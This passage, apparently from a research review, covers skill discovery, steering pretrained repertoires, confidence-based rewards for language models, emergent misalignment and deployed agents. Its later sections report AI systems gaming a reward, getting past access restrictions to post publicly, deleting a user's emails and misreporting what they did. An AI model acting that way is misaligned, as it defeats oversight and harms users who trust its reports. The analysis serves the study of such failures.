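The method relies on φ placing states close together when the agent can move between them in a few steps. Such states are usually about equally desirable, so a label for one state can also cover nearby states. The assumption that nearby states are equally desirable is weakest at the edge of a hazard, where a single step can separate a safe state from an unsafe one.

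The table shows results for the simulated Ant, averaged over five runs with 40 scripted labels each. The score is the number of safe squares on a map that the skills visited, minus the number of unsafe ones. The version of *Do's and Don'ts* used here learned from data collected during training instead of expert videos:

| Instruction | METRA | *Do's and Don'ts* | COLLIE | Hand-written weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
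| Stay in the north | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Stay within a range | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Keep out of hazardous areas | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |

The first two results show that a few labels can redirect a whole repertoire. The third is less informative, because METRA scored slightly higher than COLLIE without using the labels. If the hazards are small, an agent can make up for entering them by covering a lot of safe ground.

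With 10 labels instead of 40, the score for staying in the north fell to 801, with a standard deviation of 654, so some runs evidently did much worse than others. Tasks with image input used 100 labels.

Guidance also left many unsafe skills in the repertoire. In a later test, the Ant had to move around and lost points for entering hazardous areas. When the task was to stay within a range, COLLIE's best skill scored 674, but its average skill scored −913. Even with hand-written weights, the average was −596. An operator would still have to choose carefully among the skills.

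### From a sentence to a skill code

Once an agent has its skills, a person might prefer to ask for one in words. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, turned written instructions into skill codes for a forward-backward representation without changing the policy's weights. (Li and colleagues have since put a policy of this kind on a real humanoid.)

RLZero uses a video model to generate images of the agent following the instruction. It replaces each image with the most similar one from the agent's recorded experience and looks up the joint angles and speeds at that moment. It then averages the features B(s) over these states to get the code, much as FB-CPR does with recordings of people.

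Because the code is an average, it doesn't record the order of events. "Wave, then bow" and "bow, then wave" would produce nearly the same code. The method is therefore better suited to a continuing activity, such as running, than to a sequence of steps.

Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero with 25 instructions on four simulated bodies, with five runs per instruction. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compared each behaviour with that of a baseline policy trained on rewards from an image-and-text model, and RLZero won 104 of the 125 comparisons (83.2%). This win rate doesn't show how often RLZero carried out the instruction, because a clumsy cartwheel counts as a win if the baseline's is worse.

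The best competing method, GenRL, won 96 of 125 comparisons (76.8%), eight fewer than RLZero. That gap could easily be due to chance. RLZero's clearer advantage is speed, since it needed about 25 seconds per instruction while GenRL needed three to five hours of training.

Results varied between instructions. RLZero won all five comparisons for making a two-legged walker run like a human, but only two of five for making a four-legged robot lie still. The video model sometimes failed to generate the requested behaviour, and the image search sometimes matched the background instead of the agent or confused the walker's head with its legs.

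An operator can spot some of these failures by watching the generated video before the robot moves. If a network instead translates the instruction directly into a code, the operator has no video to check. When Sikchi and colleagues tried this on the walker, the win rate dropped from 91.4% to 65.7%.

A person can also supply a video instead of a sentence. RLZero imitated clips from YouTube and video generators. GPT-4o chose its results over those of a standard imitation method in 80% of comparisons for a two-dimensional humanoid and 100% for a three-dimensional one. The three-dimensional humanoid used an existing policy trained with recordings of human motion, so its repertoire was already close to what the videos showed.

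### Three ways to exclude a skill

Finding a wanted skill doesn't prevent anyone from using an unwanted one. Designers can try to exclude it in the policy, in the list of codes or in the controller, and each approach leaves different behaviour possible:

| Approach | What it changes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the skill in training | The policy | The behaviour in unfamiliar states, or where other rewards outweigh the penalty |
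| Remove its code | The operator's list | Similar behaviour from another code or from a switch between permitted codes |
| Constrain the controller | Which codes the controller picks | The whole repertoire, if someone replaces the controller |

#### Penalties in training

Safety-aware skill discovery, a method from 2022, lets users define safety constraints before training. As Hussonnois and colleagues describe it, a network called a safety critic learns from these constraints and steers the agent towards safe skills. They point out that the constraints protect only against dangers the user has foreseen, whereas a person who watches the training can react to new ones. BFM-Zero's safety penalties have the same limitation.

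Grillotti and colleagues required each of their A1's skills to have an expected total cost of zero or less, where a user-written function gives unsafe states a positive cost. If that function gives safe states a negative cost, safe steps can offset unsafe ones, so a skill can meet the constraint and still enter unsafe states. Ignoring discounting, ten safe steps at −0.1 each would outweigh an unsafe step at 0.5.

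Penalties can also be hard to adjust later, since a user who needs an excluded skill may have to retrain the agent. One version of HaSD avoids this by making α an input to the policy, so users can change the strength of the guidance after training. But setting α to zero brings back skills much like LSD's, including those that cross the hazards, so anyone who can change α can undo the exclusion.

#### Removing codes

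Taking a skill's code off the list is easy to reverse, but the policy can still perform the skill, and anyone who can set the policy's input directly can still request it. If the codes are continuous, the operator also has to find whole regions to block.

Named categories could make this easier. An operator could block every code for a category such as backflips if someone had labelled backflips during training. But this only helps if the policy follows the category in its code. Otherwise, a robot told to run might still do a backflip.

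#### Constraining the controller

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) combines safer skills, learned from preferences instead of an intrinsic objective, with a constrained controller. The idea is that people want different things but often agree about safety. For example, one person may want a robot to go fast and another slowly, but neither wants it to enter a dangerous area.

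A network summarises each person's choices as a skill code, and a policy learns what someone with that code would prefer. Every skill should therefore reflect the concern for safety that these people share. For a new task, a controller learns to pick codes using a reward that does not measure safety. It also gets a bonus for choosing codes that were common in training, which keeps it away from codes with unknown effects.

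Lin and Brown prove that if every skill is optimal for its users' preferences, any combination of the skills is safe. The further the skills are from optimal, the more violations are possible. The proof assumes that people prefer any safe segment to any unsafe one. In their model, this holds if the penalty for an unsafe step is more than 2L times the largest reward or loss a user can assign to a single step, where L is the length of a segment. With segments of 50 steps and rewards and losses of at most 1, the penalty must be greater than 100. The assumption is strong because people often accept a small risk for a large benefit.

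In six simulated environments, the two versions of the method averaged 2% and 3% as many safety violations as an agent trained only on the task's reward. Their normalised task scores were 0.92 and 0.93, where 1 is the score of an agent that knew the true safety rule. The reduction in violations was smaller in an environment called Reach, where the two versions had 7% and 17% as many as the reward-only agent.

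Adding a single reward learned from everyone's preferences to the task's reward gave a score of 0.82 with 5% of the violations. This approach performed worse when one user supplied ten times as much data as the others, because the learned reward then favoured that user's goals, whereas the results of Lin and Brown's method hardly changed.

A larger bonus for familiar codes made the agent safer but reduced its task score. Randomly flipping some of the preferences led to more violations but barely changed the task score, so an operator who looked only at that score might not notice that the agent had become less safe.

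### How much supervision comes back

One objection to all this guidance is that it brings back the supervision that skill discovery was meant to avoid. If someone has to label, film or describe good behaviour, they might as well train the agent on the tasks they care about. In response, *Do's and Don'ts* argues that methods without any supervision have already learned diverse behaviours, and that the next step is to make them practical for complex control by using small amounts of easily obtained data.

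This is a good reply when the guidance applies to many tasks. A robot that has learned not to flip over can avoid doing so while pursuing any goal, so 40 labels may be enough for hundreds of instructions. By contrast, the controller that Sharma and colleagues trained on DADS skills needed a reward and more training for each new goal.

The reply is weaker when the guidance specifies the tasks themselves. For example, preferring segments in which a box moves further is close to rewarding the agent for pushing the box. Naming categories also takes more work as the number of wanted behaviours grows, although the person still doesn't have to write a reward for each one.

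It is still unclear how easily ordinary users could provide such guidance. HaSD, COLLIE, the method with named categories and Lin and Brown's method all relied mainly on scripts that derived labels from formulas or rules for good behaviour. The people these methods are meant to help would not have such a formula. The only people who labelled behaviour for training were the researchers, who judged simple paths through a two-dimensional room. Judging a humanoid's gait would take longer, and people would probably disagree more often.

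## Experiments on sequence models pretrained without rewards

Most of the agents described so far built their repertoires by trying things out, but a sequence model builds its repertoire by imitating recordings, such as text or a robot's movements. It learns to predict the next word or action in a recording. Training only raises the probability that the model gives to the item that came next, so it needs no task reward.

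However, a sequence model learns its behaviours from recordings rather than by exploring or inventing skills. The people or agents in those recordings usually had goals, so the behaviours are purposeful from the start, and their coverage depends on the data, as with the skills that HiSD extracted from Minecraft recordings. It is still an open question whether someone can find a particular behaviour in the model and trigger it without also getting behaviour they didn't want.

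### Goals inside a small sequence model

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google, 2025) tests this in two simulated environments. In both, an agent must step on coloured squares in a set order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the attempt. The squares, the walls and the agent start in new places each time.

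| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the grid | 7 by 7 | 4 by 4 |
| Coloured squares | 8 | 4 |
| Action | Move one square | Set the force on eight joints |
| One subgoal | Visit two particular colours in order | Visit one colour |
| Recorded tasks | 16, with three subgoals each | 16, with three subgoals each |
| Test task | Six subgoals | Four subgoals |

The recordings contain observations and actions but no rewards and no labels for the current subgoal. Rewards had still shaped the simulated Ant's behaviour, because its recordings came from a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for following directions along the shortest path. In the grid world, a program calculated the shortest paths.

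The test tasks are longer than the recorded ones and put the subgoals in a new order. The Ant must visit colours 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, but no recorded task goes directly from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3. The grid-world recordings also contain none of the subgoal changes in the test.

#### Reading out the current subgoal

The main models have six or eight layers. Each layer adjusts a list of 256 numbers, called activations, and the model calculates its prediction from the final list. Kobayashi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the agent's current subgoal from the activations at a single moment.

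In the grid world, the probes' accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the model. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would give 25%. No classifier could always be right, because an agent heading for red often takes the same first steps as one heading for green. The probes did better as the agent's movements gave more evidence of where it was going. The model had therefore learned to track goals that last for many steps, although its training only required it to predict one step at a time.

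#### Changing the subgoal

A successful probe doesn't prove that changing the activations would change the agent's goal. To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues added a linear controller, a table of numbers U that alters the activations e partway through the model:

e ← e + Ue

Suppose the activations are only two numbers, (1, 2), and U adds half of the second number to the first. The new activations are (2, 2), and the later layers process them as usual.

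They trained one controller for each subgoal, using labels and keeping the model's weights fixed. Switching on the controllers in the right order was then enough to complete the test tasks at a high success rate. The controllers worked best near the middle of the model, whereas probes could read the subgoal from the middle layers through to the last. This makes sense if the later layers turn a subgoal into actions, because few layers remain to do this after a change near the end.

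This is strong evidence of composition, since these subgoals never followed one another in the model's training data. But someone had to label the subgoals for training and choose the right controller at every moment of the test.

### Finding the controllers without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the controllers itself. The sequence model's weights stay fixed, and the metacontroller works as follows:

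1. An encoder looks at the whole recording, including what happens later, and proposes a skill code of eight numbers at each step.
2. A switching unit outputs a number β between 0 and 1. The new code is β times the proposed code plus (1 − β) times the previous one.
3. A decoder turns the code into a controller U, which changes the activations.
4. Training adjusts all three parts so that the sequence model predicts the recorded actions better, with a penalty for proposals that stray from a standard normal distribution.

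When β is 0, the current skill continues, and when β is 1, a new one replaces it. The encoder needs information from later in the sequence because an agent's goal often becomes clear only then. The penalty limits how much of this information the codes can carry. This makes the metacontroller more likely to keep one code for a whole subgoal, and a randomly drawn code more likely to produce sensible behaviour later.

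After training, the metacontroller switched codes almost exactly when the agents in the recordings moved on to a new subgoal, although its training did not specify how often to switch. This result depended on training the sequence model first and freezing it. When the two networks were trained together, the metacontroller mostly switched only once, at the start of a recording.

The sequence model learned to represent subgoals even when the recorded experts made random mistakes, but the metacontroller found those subgoals more easily when the experts were close to optimal.

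#### Using a code directly

To check what the codes do, Kobayashi and colleagues let the Ant run with random codes and saved the ones that were active when it reached a colour. In new layouts, switching to a saved code partway through a run raised the chance of reaching the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. On the move from colour 0 to colour 1, which the recordings never showed, success rose from 10% to 24%.

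The codes therefore keep some of their meaning across situations, but an operator who relied on them would fail about two-thirds of the time. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the codes came from noisy sampling, so an operator might do better by testing several codes and keeping the best.

### Practising with codes instead of actions

For reliable control, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a policy that has no access to future data, and trained this policy with an external reward. The policy picks a code, and the sequence model acts on it until the switching unit triggers a new choice. They call this internal reinforcement learning. The agent gets one point for completing the entire test task and nothing for partial success.

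The usual alternative is to fine-tune the sequence model itself, which the experiments did with a variant of GRPO. GRPO is a standard method that runs a batch of attempts and makes the actions in the better-than-average ones more likely. If every attempt in a batch scores zero, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. This happened in nearly every batch, because the pretrained model completed the test task by chance only about once in a million attempts.

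An agent is far more likely to succeed by luck when it chooses codes than when it chooses individual moves. Suppose a random code always reached one of the four subgoals in the grid world, each with equal probability. A random sequence of six codes would then be correct on average once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts. Real codes are less reliable, but the search is still much smaller.

The comparison also included CompILE, a 2019 method that divides unlabelled recordings into skills without using a pretrained model's activations. The results cover 30 runs per method:

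| Method | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the sequence model | Failed to learn within a million attempts |
| CompILE | Success stayed close to zero |
| Metacontroller trained together with the sequence model | Success stayed close to zero |
| Metacontroller forced to choose a new code at every step | Some success at first, but no lasting improvement |
| Full metacontroller on a frozen model | High success rate |

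The fourth row helps to explain the last one. Random codes already gave a fairly good starting point, but a policy that chose a new code at every step couldn't work out which of its many choices had led to the reward. (The success rates for the Ant are relative to the experts, who completed the test task 70% of the time, so a perfect score would mean succeeding 70% of the time.)

The advantage over fine-tuning is very large, but the test suits the method well. The recordings include every subgoal that the test requires, so coverage was guaranteed, and each environment has only one test task. The operator also needs a reward and many practice attempts for each new task, as with a learned controller on DADS skills. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the setting is controlled, and they leave larger models to future work.

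Results from language models suggest why switching could matter at a larger scale. The standard way to steer these models is to add the same vector to the activations at every step. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that this conflicts with multi-step reasoning, because the best direction changes from one phase to the next. A metacontroller could in principle change the vector at the right moments, but a language model has far more possible goals than the four coloured squares.

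### Rewarding a language model's confidence

Language models normally receive external rewards after pretraining, for instance for solving a maths problem correctly. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this reward with an intrinsic objective based on the model's confidence. Its method, Intuitor, can train on problems without being given their answers.

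A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Intuitor measures self-certainty, which is how far these probabilities are from being equal. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the score at one position is

−(1/V) Σ ln(V·pⱼ)

With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 25% give a score of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The reward for an answer is its average score over all positions. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and GRPO makes the more confident ones more likely.

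Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, on 7,500 maths problems. They compared Intuitor with GRPO using correct answers, and with GRPO using the model's own most common answer in place of the correct one:

| Test | Before training | Correct answers | Most common answer | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
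| MATH500 (harder maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code does) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

Intuitor achieved most of the improvement in maths without using any correct answers, and it improved more on code, which wasn't part of the training. But some of these gains probably come from better use of abilities the model already had. A smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, and it could hardly have learned arithmetic from its own confidence. Before training, it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format.

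Zhao and colleagues also found that a model could exploit the reward. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the model in training began to end each answer with an extra problem that it had already solved. This raised the average confidence, but accuracy on the actual problems collapsed. The experiment remained stable when the scoring model changed along with the model in training.

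### Why the gains reverse

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on self-certainty and two similar rewards. Performance generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. They attribute the early gains mainly to better instruction-following, and the decline to overconfidence. The models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders a mistake. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little, although one model specialised in maths kept improving.

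In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with five intrinsic rewards. Training degraded most slowly with rewards for self-certainty and for matching the most common answer. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers very short, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

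Their explanation is that these rewards sharpen whatever the model already prefers. With voting, let p be the probability of the most common answer. If each update went all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training resists change. Suppose β is 1 and the model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time. After one round it gives that answer 80% of the time, after two rounds 92%, and after three 97%. Real updates are smaller, but they move in the same direction whether or not the answer is correct.

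To test this on real problems, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports the explanation with a different test. Training on the most common answers soon led to a collapse, but performance stayed stable when the researchers removed the cases where those answers were wrong.

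Sharpening isn't always harmful. He and colleagues found that training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable, while training on 512 or more consistently went wrong. In one run with 32 problems, nearly all the answers the model initially favoured were incorrect, but it still improved on other maths tests. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that collapse depends on how training on one problem affects the others, an effect that theories about single problems leave out. In the extreme case it describes, a model gives the same answer to every problem.

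That outcome shows how confidence differs from the objectives used for skill discovery. DADS also rewards predictability, but only if different skills have different results. Rewarding confidence alone lacks this requirement, so it makes a model more decisive but less varied, and it gives the operator no new code to set. Researchers are still trying to keep the signal useful as training continues. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), for instance, compares confidence between answers and uses only part of it as a reward.

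### When narrow training brings out broad behaviour

A later training signal can also bring out much more of a model's repertoire than anyone intended. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025 with models fine-tuned on insecure code, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Turner and colleagues then produced the effect with training data other than code.

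*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the original work included a control for intent. When the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a security class, training on that code did not have the same broad effect. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, and what the code implied about its author seems to have mattered.

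A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model behaves like a helpful assistant 98% of the time and like a malicious character 2% of the time. The assistant writes insecure code without warning 1% of the time, and the malicious character does so 50% of the time. After seeing one such example, an observer using Bayes' rule would put the probability of the malicious character at about 50%, because 0.02 × 0.5 nearly equals 0.98 × 0.01. If the user had asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would probably have written it, so the example would be no evidence of malice. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it similarly favours whatever makes the training examples more likely.

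#### Personas from pretraining

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters in four openly available models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features, which often have a recognisable theme. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant.

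They then changed single features directly. Strengthening one could make an aligned model give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, though the rate was typically lower. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought their rates back close to normal. This is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages from a pretraining dataset for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

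Such features might still be a product of the harmful fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* addresses this by identifying the relevant directions in a model's activations before that fine-tuning and comparing them with random directions. It concludes that the fine-tuning uses a persona the model already had.

#### Other explanations

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that a model learns general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour limited to one task. A model that learns only to write insecure code also has to learn not to misbehave in other settings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules for one narrow task. They didn't find a clearly better solution, in which the model learned the task equally well but stayed better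 aligned elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the one based on an existing persona, since such a persona could make the general solution easy to learn.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the model misbehaved more on some questions than on others. Its activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that a developer might be able to identify some, but not all, of the risks in advance.

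*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reproduced the misalignment but found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Most of the apparent, almost immediate recovery after training on a few good examples came from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned and then aligned again, repeatedly.

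These results make it hard to say how large or lasting the effect is in general, but training for one behaviour can still change others, which is a problem for anyone trying to steer a model. Similarly, changing an entangled skill code to steer a car can turn on its headlights. The repeated reversals also suggest that good examples changed which behaviour the model produced without removing the alternative. If so, further training has the same weakness as taking a skill's code off an operator's list, because the model can still produce the unwanted behaviour.

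## What deployed agents do and do not show

People already use agents built on language models to write software, browse the web and do office work. Much of what these agents can do comes from pretraining, which uses no task reward. But developers train them much further before release, partly to make them follow instructions, so they don't clearly show whether a repertoire learned without rewards can be steered.

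### How developers train language agents

Anthropic pretrained Claude Opus 4.7 on large and varied datasets, then gave it "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant with the values described in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, including preference data from reinforcement learning.

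Post-training can combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the responses in selected examples of good behaviour. Each stage uses different material:

| Stage | What the model learns from | External reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, code and other recordings | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Selected examples of good responses | No, but someone chose the examples |
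| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts | Yes |

OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 went through a lot of reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training teaches the company's models to reason before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI also worked on the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, at every stage from choosing the mix of pretraining data to grading the model's attempts.

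This process is closer to the fine-tuning test in the benchmark by Laskin and colleagues than to the tests in which a controller must use a frozen repertoire. After release, a written instruction serves much the same purpose as a skill code, but the developer has already rewarded the model for responding well to instructions.

Repertoires learned from intrinsic objectives seem to be further from everyday use. The tests on D'Kitty, ANYmal, the A1 and the G1 were all research experiments. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) place robots that choose their own goals and learn throughout their lives at the top of a scale of autonomy, and call this level "remote from the applied requirements of robotics". Most robots have a specific purpose, so their makers have little reason to start with a repertoire for no particular task. But van Lier and colleagues expect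 such methods to help where nobody can fully specify the task or the surroundings in advance. A company could also use intrinsic objectives in part of its training without disclosing it.

### Two conclusions people draw from pretraining

The hopeful conclusion is that pretraining supplies the ability and a modest signal afterwards can direct it. Choosing a behaviour takes much less information than building one. If a model already has 1,024 behaviours and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of those remaining, 10 answers are enough to pick one. Intuitor's gains in maths fit this conclusion, since they seem to have come largely from abilities the models already had.

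One worry is that any repertoire broad enough to be useful also contains behaviour that nobody wants. For example, a model that can find security flaws to fix them can also find them to break in. Later training may make the unwanted behaviour rare without removing it. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) describes the dominant practice as biasing a pretrained model's weights towards acceptable responses, and warns that training can also produce unwanted values that are hard to detect with benchmarks. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misbehaviour, is another reason for this worry.

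Both conclusions could be true. A small signal may work so well because it leaves most of the repertoire in place. In practice, whether making a behaviour rare is good enough depends partly on how long the agent works. Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being unacceptable. A task of 100 actions then has a 1% chance of including at least one unacceptable action, while a task of 10,000 actions has a 63% chance. Real actions aren't independent, but an agent that works for days needs a much lower failure rate per action than one that answers a single question.

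### The safety argument about open-ended search

Researchers debated this problem before language agents became common. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses open-ended search, which keeps producing new and varied results instead of working towards one fixed goal. Its main example is biological evolution. Skill discovery is a limited form of open-ended search, since it rewards variety but ends with a fixed repertoire.

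What the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agent pursues can differ. DIAYN-style training produced motionless poses because the algorithm's reward didn't match what the designer wanted. An agent that can itself learn may also develop its own drives. For example, evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and humans ended up with a hunger that leads many of them to overeat.

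Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such gaps are always bad. They count the human ability to question inherited drives and pursue justice or friendship instead among the best things about humanity. But a designer who wants an agent to do as it is told can't rely on it to depart from its training only in admirable ways.

Their evidence on control comes from nature and is mixed. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But Australians released cane toads to control a pest, and the toads did great ecological damage without solving the problem.

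Breeders shape an animal that evolution has already produced, while releasing toads changes an ecosystem that keeps reacting. Directing a finished repertoire is more like breeding, which is encouraging. But breeding takes many rounds of selection, so it is not clearly a modest signal, and it does not give complete control, since even tame dogs can bite.

Ecoffet and colleagues also pose the problem of finding good behaviours without ever trying a disastrous one, which they call selective discovery. One test they suggest is to discover as many new policies as possible without running any that crash into a wall. This is harder than excluding a skill after it has been discovered, because the search algorithm must predict which behaviours are dangerous before running them.

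#### When a safety test goes out of date

The position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), which now includes incidents from 2026, defines a system as open-ended if it keeps producing outputs that are both novel and learnable. Outputs are novel if an observer who stops learning will eventually find later ones harder to predict, and learnable if an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them.

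A system can pass a safety test and later become unsafe. Given what the observer knows today, the expected harm from next week's output may be within the limit people will accept, while the expected harm from next year's output exceeds it. The system would then pass a test that covers only next week's outputs.

This argument applies less well to a frozen repertoire. Once training stops, the agent gains no new skills and an operator has time to test the existing ones, although new surroundings and new sequences of skills can still produce unexpected behavior. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are "not yet widely deployed". They see current agents as partly open-ended, because many can store memories or change their own settings. In one incident they describe, an agent shortened its record of a long session and lost an instruction to ask before acting. It then began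 deleting the user's emails.

They also reply to three objections:

- Groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a less constrained one.
- Open-ended methods can make AI safer. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which uses ideas from open-ended search to generate training data that improved a model's safety. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict.
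- Constraints may be ineffective, or so strict that they remove the benefits of open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues reply that they are asking for early safety analysis, not broad limits on development.

The second objection is the strongest of the three, because a search for varied failures is also a good way to write safety tests.

#### An unsafe choice with a safe one available

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how an outdated safety check can keep bad behaviour in use. Language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that check permissions, mostly to reduce the computation they needed. In one example, a program saves time by storing the answer to a permission check until a version number changes, and it passes every test. Then the service adds a rule that lets someone withdraw permission without changing that number, so the program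 acts on an outdated answer. The original, slower program still works correctly.

Each system kept an archive of earlier programs and their test scores. When the systems kept using the old scores, 22 of 48 runs ended with an unsafe program, even though the archive in each of those runs contained a correct one. After Zhang and colleagues refreshed the scores, no run ended with a program that was unsafe on the original tests. On separate tests, the number of runs that ended with an unsafe program fell from 25 to 3.

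These programs did not come from reward-free training, but the result is relevant to any repertoire that contains both good and bad options. Up-to-date tests were enough to guide the choice of program in most cases, which fits the hopeful conclusion. But the unsafe programs stayed in the archive, as expected under the worried conclusion, and an outdated score was enough to keep them running.

It is still unclear how much such checks can guarantee. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open question which safety properties still hold after a series of different updates. Van Lier and colleagues argue that perfect alignment is impossible, and that designers should instead keep the remaining risk limited, justified and open to reassessment.

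### Two cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had it enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed those instructions, got past the restrictions on outside access and posted publicly.

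The work itself was good, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The model failed only at respecting the limits of the task.

OpenAI also saw cases in which each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not, a problem similar to the boxing robot's backward lean. It paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

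The other case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it had also become less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits.

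OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that when describing its work, the new model more often left out obstacles it had met. OpenAI is investigating why.

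### Why the cases cannot isolate pretraining

Supporters of either conclusion could cite these cases. OpenAI used further training to reduce the failures it found, but those failures appeared in models that had already been through extensive post-training.

Neither reading separates the effects of pretraining from those of rewards. A model might get past a restriction because it learned how from text, because rewards for finishing tasks taught it to persist, or because it lost track of an instruction. OpenAI's success with training for memory suggests that forgetting played some part. Its earlier models usually stopped at such restrictions, which suggests that pretraining alone doesn't produce this persistence. But OpenAI doesn't say that the models differed only in their later training.

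An experiment could separate the causes by varying one stage at a time:

| | Ordinary pretraining data | Data with few examples of evading restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Few task rewards | Model A | Model B |
| Many task rewards | Model C | Model D |

Rewards would be a likely cause if C misbehaved much more than A, and the pretraining data would be a likely cause if C misbehaved much more than D. Both OpenAI cases involve only models like C, so they allow neither comparison. Comparing successive releases doesn't help much either, because developers tend to change several stages at once.

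Observing a finished agent without rewarding it would not solve this problem, because any rewards used earlier have already shaped its tendencies. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) asks a useful question about those tendencies, namely what a capable agent does when nothing specifies which activities are worth pursuing.

The cases also give little evidence of how often such failures happen, because OpenAI doesn't report how many long tasks its internal model completed without trouble.

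### Measuring ability and restraint separately

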